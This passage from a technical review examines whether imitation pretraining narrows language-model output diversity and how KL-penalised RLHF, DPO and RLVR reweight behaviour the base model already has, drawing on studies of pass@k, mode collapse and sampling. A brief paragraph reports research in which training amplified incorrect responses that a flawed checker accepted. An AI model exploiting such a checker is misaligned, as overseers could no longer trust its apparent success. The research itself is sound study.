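| Pythia 1B | 263 | 242 | 7.9% | 32.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 266 | 236 | 11.2% | 35.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 266 | 240 | 9.9% | 34.5% |

Every model's output is less varied than its training text, but the gap has no steady relation to model size. In Pythia, the gap widens with size and then partly narrows. The two OLMo models have almost the same gap despite a sevenfold difference in size, though they also belong to different generations. These figures support the claim that imitation loses some variety, but not that larger imitators lose more.

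Wu and Farnia measured the loss of variety by counting the countries named in 20,000 continuations from OLMo 1B and in the matching training text. The training text included 95 countries, with an effective number of 54, meaning the mentions were as varied as if 54 countries appeared equally often. Plain sampling produced 83 countries, with an effective number of 42. Under greedy decoding, the United Kingdom and the United States together received 40% of all mentions, compared with 13% in the training text.

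Answers can become less common without disappearing, however. When Wu and Farnia sampled 1,000 endings to "A vibrant city in Northern America is", Toronto and Vancouver took about 20% each, but Miami appeared 1.8% of the time and Philadelphia 1.0%. Such answers are well within effective support, and later training could easily reach them. Wu and Farnia raised the measured variety by giving more weight to uncommon continuations that a model had already produced, without generating new ones.

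Image generators have a similar shortfall in variety. Real photos from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, had an effective number of 54. Of four generators given ImageNet's category labels, the closest, DiT-XL-2, reached 50 and the furthest, BigGAN, reached 17. When generators were given captions instead, the best, SDXL, reached 30, compared with 41 for real photos. The generators differ in design and training as well as size, so these results do not isolate an effect of scale.

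### How both findings can be true

Length explains part of the disagreement. If a model had a 0.1% chance of derailing at each token, 0.4% of its four-token continuations would derail, compared with 64% of its 1,024-token texts. The excess that Cao and colleagues measured would hardly show in the short continuations. But this does not explain why those continuations have too little variety, and the shortfall persists in longer ones. Under plain sampling, with eight-token openings and 64-token continuations, it was 6% for OLMo 1B and about 10% for Pythia 1B.

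The shortfall also depends on the amount of context. When Wu and Farnia lengthened the openings to 32 tokens, the shortfall at 64 tokens fell to 4% for OLMo and 5% for Pythia. A longer opening limits how both people and models can plausibly continue the text. Cao and colleagues gave their models 128 tokens, and with that much context the shortfall might be smaller still.

Decoding cannot explain the conflict, because both studies sampled from the full distribution. But decoding does affect how entropy changes over the course of a text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, sampled with a top-p of 0.9 and found that entropy usually fell as a text went on. Inserting unexpected text raised it again. Both results fit the rare-token explanation, since top-p removes most of the tokens that would derail a model.

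The metric probably matters most. Token entropy counts every distinct string as different, so garbled text raises it a great deal. The embedding measure treats similar texts as nearly the same, so ten thousand garbled strings may add little to it. Suppose a model answers the question about cars with 66% for closure, 28.5% against, 0.5% balanced and 5% gibberish. Its entropy is 1.17 bits, higher than the public's 1.04, even if all the gibberish counts as a single answer. Among the sensible answers alone, the entropy is only 0.93 bits, and the balanced answer is half as common as it should be. A model can be too random overall while its sensible answers are too uniform. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither paper applies the other's measure to its own samples.

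If this is right, raising the temperature is a poor way to restore lost variety. Wu and Farnia had to raise it to about 1.9 before OLMo's short continuations matched the training text on their measure, and the resulting text matched the training data less well in other respects. Long texts need a temperature below 1.

### Larger models and better knowledge

Comparisons between model sizes are harder to interpret without human text as a reference. Suppose a small model completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra half the time and Sydney the other half, while a larger one says Canberra 95% of the time and Sydney otherwise. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.29, but only because the larger model is less likely to give the wrong answer. A well-calibrated model's entropy equals its log loss, which falls with scale, so some decline in entropy is expected as prediction improves. The decline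 is evidence for premise 1 only if the larger model is less varied than the data or drops good answers.

A larger model can give fewer distinct answers because it is right more often. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) reports that in 64 attempts at each problem of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave about 37 distinct final answers and a 14-billion-parameter model about 30. Each problem has only one correct answer, so any others were wrong. If every wrong attempt gave a different answer, a rise in accuracy from 44% to 54% would account for the whole difference.

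Yet the smaller model's variety was useful. Training larger models on its attempts improved their results, and the improvement disappeared when the researchers filtered those attempts to be no more varied than the large model's own. Attempts that end in wrong answers can evidently still contain approaches worth learning from.

Results are mixed on open-ended tasks, which avoid the problem of the single right answer. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters continue stories. As size increased, variety of vocabulary rose steadily, variety of meaning stayed level, and variety of sentence structure peaked at 7 billion parameters and then declined. However, they collected one story per prompt and compared stories across prompts, so a model that always wrote the same story for a given prompt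 could still score well. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many alternatives remain for any one request.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) compared small and large models within the same families and found that the larger ones generally produced more variety of meaning in both code and prose, though their vocabulary in prose was slightly less varied. Two other studies found less variety in larger models. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), larger models gave a less diverse set of facts about a topic. The paper suggests that they memorize more and so repeat the same material. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the share of unique answers fell with size while quality rose. On open-ended questions, models of 8 and 14 billion parameters did best on a measure that combined the two.

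These results are less contradictory than they seem. Small models produce more nonsense and errors, which count as variety unless a study filters for quality. Counting all distinct answers therefore tends to favor small models, while counting only good answers tends to favor larger ones. The count of good answers matters more for later alignment, because reinforcement learning needs good answers to reward. Some of the models, including those Guo and colleagues used for stories, were also instruction-tuned, so part of any trend may come from post-training.

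### More text and more selective text

All the comparisons so far vary model size, sometimes together with the training data. Guo and colleagues also provide some evidence on the amount of text. They had checkpoints from OLMo's pretraining continue the same kind of stories. Variety of vocabulary was very high at first, when the model produced random tokens, dropped sharply by the first checkpoint after 2 billion tokens, and then rose for the rest of pretraining. Variety of meaning increased early and then leveled off, while variety of sentence structure settled into a narrow range. After the initial drop, training on more text did not make the stories more alike, the opposite of what premise 1 predicts for this kind of scaling.

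Selection is the most likely of the four kinds to narrow a model, but the evidence is indirect. Guo and colleagues observed that Qwen2.5, whose developers filtered its data only for quality, wrote more varied stories than Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo, whose developers also filtered for privacy and safety. The models differ in many other ways, so the filters may not be the cause. Cao and colleagues found that entropy calibration improves somewhat faster with size in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 than in older families, and they suspect this is because developers now finish pretraining on better but less diverse text. If so, some of the apparent progress in calibration comes from narrower data.

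Wu and Farnia's measurements cannot settle this because they compare each model with its own training corpus. If a filter had removed every balanced text about cars, a model that never gave a balanced answer would show no shortfall on that question. Also, none of these studies varies how many times a model trains on the same text, which is the kind of scaling that made the balanced answer disappear in the toy learner.

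## Why preference tuning and reinforcement learning tend to reweight existing behavior

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imitation training affects later preference tuning in two ways. The imitating model supplies the outputs that people or programs judge, and the KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to it. The penalty determines the target distribution, and the supply of outputs determines whether training reaches it. Both hinder rare behavior, but to very different degrees.

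### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let π0(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives to answer y on prompt x. To keep the examples simple, the base model serves as the reference here. If r(x,y) is the reward, tuning maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·D(π‖π0)

where the average is over answers from the tuned model π. With natural logarithms, this is the sum over answers of π(y|x)·[r(x,y) − β·ln(π(y|x)/π0(y|x))]. The distribution that maximizes it is

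π*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β·ln(π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β·ln Z(x). Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

J(π) = β·ln Z(x) − β·D(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. This result predates language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof.

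Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. This is easiest to see by comparing two answers a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)]·exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward. If the balanced answer about cars has a reward of 1, the one-sided answers have a reward of 0 and β is 0.1, that factor is e^10, or about 22,000. The probability of the balanced answer rises from 1% to 99.6%. The remaining 0.4% is divided between the two one-sided answers in their original ratio of 60 to 39.

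When a reward only separates right answers from wrong ones, lowering β brings π* closer to the base model's distribution restricted to right answers. A developer could get that restricted distribution without further training by sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer, so tuning in this case reweights existing behavior.

The optimum of reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward and a KL penalty of weight β would not reduce pass@k. It multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by the same factor, exp(1/β), so the chance of at least one success can't fall for any number of attempts. If pass@k falls at large k after RLVR, as several experiments have found, the cause must be some way that training departs from this optimum.

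### How rare a behavior can be

The table shows the probability of a behavior at the optimum when it earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.

| Probability in the base model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | under 0.000001% | 0.002% | 33% |
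| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, a behavior with a base probability of one in a million reaches a probability of only about 2%. To reach 50%, it needs a reward advantage of β·ln(999,999), or about 13.8β, which is 1.38 here. Halving β has a disproportionately large effect because it doubles the exponent. A behavior with a base probability of exactly zero never appears, because zero times any factor is zero.

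The penalty is often much weaker than in the table. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. A reward advantage of 1 then multiplies the odds by e^1000, or about 10^434. That would be enough to raise the probability of one specific thousand-token text to 50%, even if the base model gave each token a probability of only 37%. At such settings, the penalty hardly limits what tuning can reach at the optimum, and the practical limit is whether training finds the behavior at all.

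### DPO aims at the same optimum

This analysis also applies to DPO, even though DPO involves no reward model and no sampling during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the same formula. The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model of human choices, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the reward for a is higher by 1, people prefer it to b 73% of the time.

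The expression for the reward given above can replace r in this model. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so β·ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference. This matters because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and is too expensive to compute. What remains depends only on the two models' probabilities, and training minimizes the loss

−ln σ( β·ln[π(w|x)/π0(w|x)] − β·ln[π(l|x)/π0(l|x)] )

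averaged over comparisons, where w is the answer the person preferred and l is the other one. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that rewriting the reward this way excludes no pattern of Bradley–Terry preferences. If people prefer the balanced answer 73% of the time, its base probability is one in a million and β is 0.1, the ideal result of DPO is again about 2%.

In that example, people prefer the balanced answer, but the optimum still produces one-sided ones 98% of the time. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens whenever the base model's log odds against the better answer (here 13.8) exceed the reward difference divided by β (here 10). The DPO loss can then fall a long way while the model still favors the worse answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives in such cases, and they propose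 adding a constraint that makes the preferred answer more likely. However, with enough comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest at π* whether or not π* favors the better answer. Their condition is more useful as a test of when the shared optimum falls short of what people want.

DPO and RLHF give different results when the network cannot represent π*, as *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) explains. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a three-answer example in which DPO lowers the expected reward even with unlimited comparisons, while RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise it. Whether DPO fails in this example depends on how often people compare each pair of answers.

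### What training never samples

Most reinforcement learning on language models is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own current outputs. Suppose training visits a question 1,000 times and samples 64 answers each time. A behavior with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given answer has a 94% chance of never appearing in those 64,000 answers.

If imitation training makes a behavior a thousand times rarer, the reward advantage it needs at the optimum rises by only 6.9β, but finding it takes a thousand times as many samples. So if scale narrows a model, it should harm later reinforcement learning mainly by making some behaviors harder to sample.

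Reinforcement learning may also need more than one success to learn a rare behavior. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games, where they knew the correct action and its probability exactly. They then used GRPO, a common method that draws a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the correct action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups containing a success predicted which runs would learn it, and a run with about 35 such groups had an even chance. This number remained the right predictor for groups of 4 to 256 attempts and models of 1.3 to 85 million parameters, but the threshold varied with the model and the training settings.

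If a threshold of 35 applied to the question about cars, a balanced answer with a probability of 1% would need about 74 groups of 64 attempts. With a probability of one in a million, it would need about 550,000 groups, or 35 million attempts.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid this cost. They define a coverage coefficient C as the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any answer. In a simplified class of models, they prove that any algorithm that reaches the model by sampling from it needs, in the worst case and up to constants, at least

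min{ C, exp(R/β) }

samples, where R is the largest possible reward. For the one-in-a-million behavior at β = 0.05, that is about a million.

Algorithms that seek out informative answers can learn from a modest number of judged answers even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently in general. Good coverage is therefore needed to limit computation, rather than to limit how many answers someone has to judge.

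Foster and colleagues also describe a partial solution, exploring at each step instead of over whole answers. Suppose an answer requires 20 choices in a row, and the model makes each correctly half the time. It will produce the complete correct answer about once in a million attempts. An algorithm that can return to a partial answer and judge which continuation is more promising only has to find the correct choices one at a time. This requires extra assumptions about how well the model can represent the value of partial answers.

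*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training that rewards only final answers. The number of reward queries needed is polynomial when the base model already gives the right answer with reasonable likelihood. Otherwise, in the worst case, any algorithm may need exponentially many queries to improve much on the base model.

### When every sample earns the same reward

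Reinforcement learning updates a model based on differences in reward. If all 64 answers in a GRPO group are one-sided and earn 0, none scores above the group's average, so the group contributes nothing to the reward signal.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that this problem does not come from sampling alone. The gradient is the direction and rate at which changes in the parameters would raise the expected reward. For a single prompt, they show that

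size of the gradient ≤ 6·L·γ·s^(2/3)

where L is the length of the answer in tokens, γ measures how strongly the token scores respond to the parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. When nearly all answers earn the same reward, s is close to zero and so is the gradient, whether that reward is good or bad.

Suppose a model makes a single softmax choice in which the right answer has probability q. Reinforcement learning increases q, and the gradient with respect to the right answer's score is q(1 − q). Supervised finetuning on a written example increases ln q, and its gradient is 1 − q. If q is one in a million, the supervised gradient is almost 1, about a million times larger than the reinforcement learning gradient, even when the latter is computed exactly. In a simplified linear setting, Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning needs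 time that grows at least in proportion to 1/s², where s is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while supervised finetuning needs time proportional to ln(1/s). For s = 0.001, 1/s² is a million and ln(1/s) is about 7.

To test this without the difficulty of exploration, they used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They pretrained each network to spread its probability over several labels per input, then made a single label correct. For some inputs, pretraining had left out the correct label. Reinforcement learning failed to learn those inputs in a reasonable time but easily learned the others. Supervised finetuning quickly learned both kinds.

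The same pattern appeared in older language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of seven text-generation datasets, many prompts had almost no variation in reward under the pretrained model, although the average reward was low. On one of these, a question-answering task about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher temperatures and an entropy bonus did not improve on that. Reinforcement learning after supervised finetuning reached 0.54.

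### When the target has a single mode

The optimum, π*, can also lack variety among good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal if it gives high probability to all high-reward outputs. They identify two common situations in which π* is not multimodal, so even training that reached π* exactly would not produce a multimodal policy.

Suppose balanced answers come in two forms, a list of arguments with a base probability of 0.9% and a dialogue between two residents with a base probability of 0.1%. If a reward model scores the list 0.1 higher, the odds of a list over a dialogue grow by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, they grow by a factor of more than 10^43, and the dialogue virtually disappears. A small difference in taste or an error in the reward model can thus eliminate a good form of answer.

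If the list and the dialogue earn the same reward, their ratio stays at 9 to 1 for every value of β. Weakening the penalty makes balanced answers more common overall, but it doesn't make the dialogue more common relative to the list. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1, so a correct solution that is much more likely than the others under the base model is also much more likely under the optimal policy.

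GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the training runs produced a model that gave only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favored. The optimum would have kept the base model's balance between the two numbers, so equal rewards do not fully explain this result. Something in the training process must also favor the more common answer.

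*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes that pressure to the practice of maximizing average reward. The simplest case is a softmax with one adjustable score per answer and no penalty. If two answers with probabilities p1 and p2 both earn 1, and the average reward is V, then under the exact gradient

rate of change of ln(p1/p2) = (p1 − p2)·(1 − V)

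The ratio of the more common answer to the less common one keeps growing until the average reward reaches its maximum. If the model starts with 0.9% on the list, 0.1% on the dialogue and 99% on one-sided answers (treated as one option), then by the time training reaches 99% balanced answers, the list is about 800 times as likely as the dialogue. The dialogue is at 0.13%, barely above where it started, whereas π* would have raised it to about 10%. A KL penalty opposes this pressure but does not remove it.

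GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA, which changes the rewards and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone. In each batch it takes the good answer z that the base model finds most likely, and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β·[ln π0(z) − ln π0(y)]

The extra term exactly cancels the differences in the base model's probabilities for good answers, so all good answers are equally likely at the new optimum. The dialogue would receive a bonus of β·ln 9, or 0.22 at β = 0.1. In the test with 1 and 2, the model learned to produce both numbers about equally often in many of the runs with MARA.

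A 1.7-billion-parameter base model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer to open-ended questions. The average was 3.88 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.14 to 4.62 with MARA. Reward on the test questions also rose. But a measure of variety in meaning stayed below the base model's level with either method. MARA can give its bonus only to answers that appear in the batch, so it does not help with behavior that training never samples.

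*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the advantage that common outcomes have. The KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse, only to keep the model close to its starting point.

### Why this is a tendency and not a law

The formula for π* treats the probability of each answer as a separate quantity, but a network computes them all from the same weights. Rewarding balance on the question about cars can therefore also change the probabilities of answers about cycle lanes or housing, including answers that training never sampled. Whether this happens depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar.

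*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolates this effect by comparing a policy that shares its weights across prompts with separate policies for each prompt. The checker wrongly accepted certain incorrect responses, and the experiment varied how many prompts had the same accepted error while holding the overall rate of false acceptance fixed. The base model gave these responses 12.8% of the time. Training the shared policy raised that rate to 16.0% when every prompt had the same error, but lowered it to 2.5% when the errors had little in common, even though the checker accepted them. For the separate policies, the number of prompts with the same error made almost no difference. Updates from other prompts can therefore amplify or suppress a rewarded behavior.

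Reinforcement learning can change outputs that were never sampled during training, because all outputs depend on the same weights, but it may do so by drawing on what the base model has already learned. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) identified internal features (patterns of activity in the network) that helped a tuned model on tasks it had not trained on. Switching these features off in a tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made it fail over 40% of the questions it had previously answered correctly on two benchmarks. Turning up the same features in the base model substantially improved its results without further training. The base model seems to have had much of the necessary knowledge but rarely used it.

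Small steps can also compound when a training run periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, as some do, including ProRL according to Wu, Xuan and colleagues. Each replacement changes the optimum, so no single optimum limits the run. At β = 0.1, one round takes the one-in-a-million behavior to 2.2%. If that model becomes the new reference, a second round multiplies the odds by 22,000 again and takes the behavior to 99.8%.

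Training can also reach a rare behavior in stages, even when the reference model stays fixed. Suppose one answer in a thousand mentions an opposing argument, and one in a thousand of those gives it equal space. If only answers that give both sides equal space earn reward, the model must happen to produce a one-in-a-million answer before training can reinforce it. If mentioning the opposing argument earns partial reward, training can make that common first, and the balanced answer then appears about once in a thousand draws. Someone has to design a reward for the intermediate step, and that step must lead toward the desired behavior.

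The KL penalty may also be absent or take another form. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, note that β is often set to 0 when a program checks the answers. Any policy that produces only the highest-rewarded outputs then maximizes the objective, however unlikely those outputs were under the base model. The base model still matters because training starts from it. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that if the direction of the KL penalty is reversed, the optimal policy can produce outputs that had zero probability under the base model.

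Mittal and colleagues compared rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems with rewarding answers to which the base model assigned high probability, using the same reinforcement learning procedure for both. On easier problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.9% with the correctness reward and 63.5% with the likelihood reward, but further training on likelihood reduced its score to 19.6% as it drifted toward short answers. On harder problems, the correctness reward was consistently better.

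Favoring likely answers works like lowering the sampling temperature, so it would make the balanced answer about cars rarer. A reward for balance makes that answer more common. These experiments measured success on a single attempt, so they do not show that the rewarded models could solve anything entirely new.

Supervised finetuning and distillation train a model on outputs from outside it. DPO can also use comparisons between answers from other sources, in which case Rafailov and colleagues recommend first finetuning the reference model on the preferred answers.

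A small amount of such help can be enough. On the story questions, Razin and colleagues gave the model supervised training on 1% of the prompts, with 40% of the usual number of steps. Reinforcement learning then reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full supervised training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and dataset, and found that supervised finetuning maintained or increased the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks. For behavior that people or another model can demonstrate, a few examples can therefore make a one-in-a-million answer common enough for reinforcement learning to find regularly.

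## Evidence that reinforcement learning favors answers the base model already gives

If RLVR reached the optimum of its KL-penalized objective, no problem would become harder for the model to solve. But in practice, training often produces a model that is more likely than its base model to succeed on the first attempt, yet solves fewer problems when both get hundreds of attempts. Many researchers take this as evidence for the elicitation theory, and so for premise 2.

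### Crossing pass@k curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion), and paired each model with a version trained using GRPO with a reward only for correct final answers. They tested each pair on six benchmarks, from GSM8K (school word problems) to AIME 2024. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and at most 16,384 tokens per answer).

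The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts per problem. Two other trained models with high AIME scores started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind. Programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

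Training raised the average by increasing the number of Minerva problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always solved. There were fewer problems that it solved 10% or 20% of the time, but more that it never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

Changes to the training method made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms and compared each resulting model's pass@1 with the base model's pass@256. On held-out problems from the same source as the training problems, the trained models scored 42.6 to 43.9 points lower. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. It also scored higher when the researchers raised the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy, so lower entropy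 explains only part of the gap.

### Checking the base model's successes

A base model could outscore the trained model at large k by guessing. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing does not seem to explain most of the rare successes, though the AIME check covers very few problems. The programming results are stronger evidence against guessing, because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

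The researchers also asked whether the base model would have written the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln P(token t | the tokens before it) )

For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers each from the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning. They then measured the perplexity of every answer under the base model, which is lower when that model assigns the answer's tokens higher probability on average. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's lowest-perplexity answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contained these reasoning paths.

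This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from only two problems and because perplexity is an average, which can hide a rare but decisive step. A single token with a probability of one in a million would raise the perplexity of a thousand-token answer by only 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never produce that token.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k tested. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Since a network of that size can learn to solve more problems, the reinforcement-trained version was limited by what its training found and not by the size of the network.

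### Reinforcement learning after a known pretraining mixture

These comparisons cannot trace an answer back to pretraining, because Qwen's developers have not published its training data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data combined mathematical documents with up to three collections of worked solutions in recognizable formats: TinyGSM (12.3 million solutions in code), OpenMathInstruct1 (1.8 million, also in code) and OpenMathInstruct2 (14 million in ordinary language). They then ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems and sorted the models' answers by format.

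A small model that had seen all three collections wrote almost only TinyGSM-style code after one pass over the problems. Its accuracy rose most during that switch, and its pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. Raising the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some answers in ordinary language and kept pass@64 steady, with a similar pass@1. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so a penalty that weak does not reliably protect rare answers.

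Reinforcement learning usually favored the most accurate format, but not always. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and training moved it to TinyGSM. Another model, pretrained on eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four, began with a similar split. Its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, but training moved it to OpenMathInstruct1 and its overall accuracy dropped. This failure is more worrying for alignment than a general loss of variety, because training suppressed the better behavior even though the reward was correct and that behavior was common at the start.

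Zhao and colleagues also varied model size and data repetition in pretraining, and both results bear on premise 1. With the same data, the larger model settled on solutions in ordinary language and became more accurate than the small one. Repeating TinyGSM up to eight times in the pretraining of small models raised both pass@1 and pass@64 after reinforcement learning. If tuning draws on what pretraining supplied, more imitation of the right kind gives it more to draw on, so premise 2 can be true while the conclusion about scale is false. However, the tests covered only the skill that the repeated data taught, so they don't show how repetition affected other behaviors.

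### Which problems drop out

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looked for problems that a model can no longer solve after reinforcement learning. Zhou trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model three times with GRPO on competition mathematics and drew 256 answers to each test problem. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 changed little, from 69.1% to 68.3%.

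Zhou then sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's success rate, using separate samples for sorting and measuring so that lucky successes would not bias the result. The losses were on problems the base model solved between about 0.2% and 10% of the time, where pass@256 dropped by 39 points.

Zhou's explanation starts with the small groups of answers used in training, 8 per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of these groups contain no correct answer and give no signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the shared weights and make the model more confident in general. The model can then stop producing the rare correct answer before training has reinforced it often enough to preserve it.

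Zhou applied GRPO only to problems that the base model had solved at least once in eight attempts, and used a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the base model on the rest. Pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. The 39-point loss disappeared, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably cause it.

The size of the loss is uncertain because Zhou's counts are inconsistent. One table lists an average of 654 lost problems among the rarely solved ones, but another lists only 201 among all problems. The direction of the change was the same in all three runs.

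A much smaller result shows why sample size matters. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a run with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the number solved within 64 attempts fell from 20 to 19. The ten problems that the base model missed remained unsolved after training, which Verma regards as the clearest sign of sharpening. But a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so the ten may include problems that the base model can solve, but rarely. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result but described it as decisive only for that setup.

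### What changes inside the network

The evidence above comes from outputs, but Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked at internal activity in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at 13 points during RLVR. They took GSM8K problems the model had solved, planted an arithmetic error in an early step, and trained simple classifiers to detect the error from the network's activity. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random example with an error above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5. For one type of error, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 points, with no trend, and scores for the other two types were just as stable. Another classifier scored 0.93 at distinguishing early from late versions of the model by their activity at the final answer, but could hardly distinguish them by their activity during the reasoning.

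Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes the model's outputs but not how it represents reasoning errors. This fits elicitation, but the test was not demanding. The model had already been instruction-tuned, and the first measurement came after 200 training steps. Pass@1 also rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement for an internal change to explain.

Their pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. A rise at large k usually suggests that training expanded the range of problems the model can solve, but they take it as proof that the base model already had the knowledge. The evidence for expansion is weak here because the rise amounts to three of the 128 problems tested.

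### Whether sharpening alone explains the gains

Elicitation and distribution sharpening are different claims. Sharpening makes likely answers more likely, whether or not they are right. A reward can also make an unlikely answer more likely because it is right, even if the base model already gives that answer sometimes. If sharpening explained all the gains from reinforcement learning, a developer could get the same gains from the base model without a reward.

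In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) aimed to sample each complete answer y with a probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p is the base model's distribution and α is 4. This method, power sampling, differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose a model gives 40% to one answer that begins with "Yes" and 30% to each of two answers that begin with "No". Power sampling with α = 2 raises the first answer to 47%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first words, 40% and 60%, which lowers that answer to 31%.

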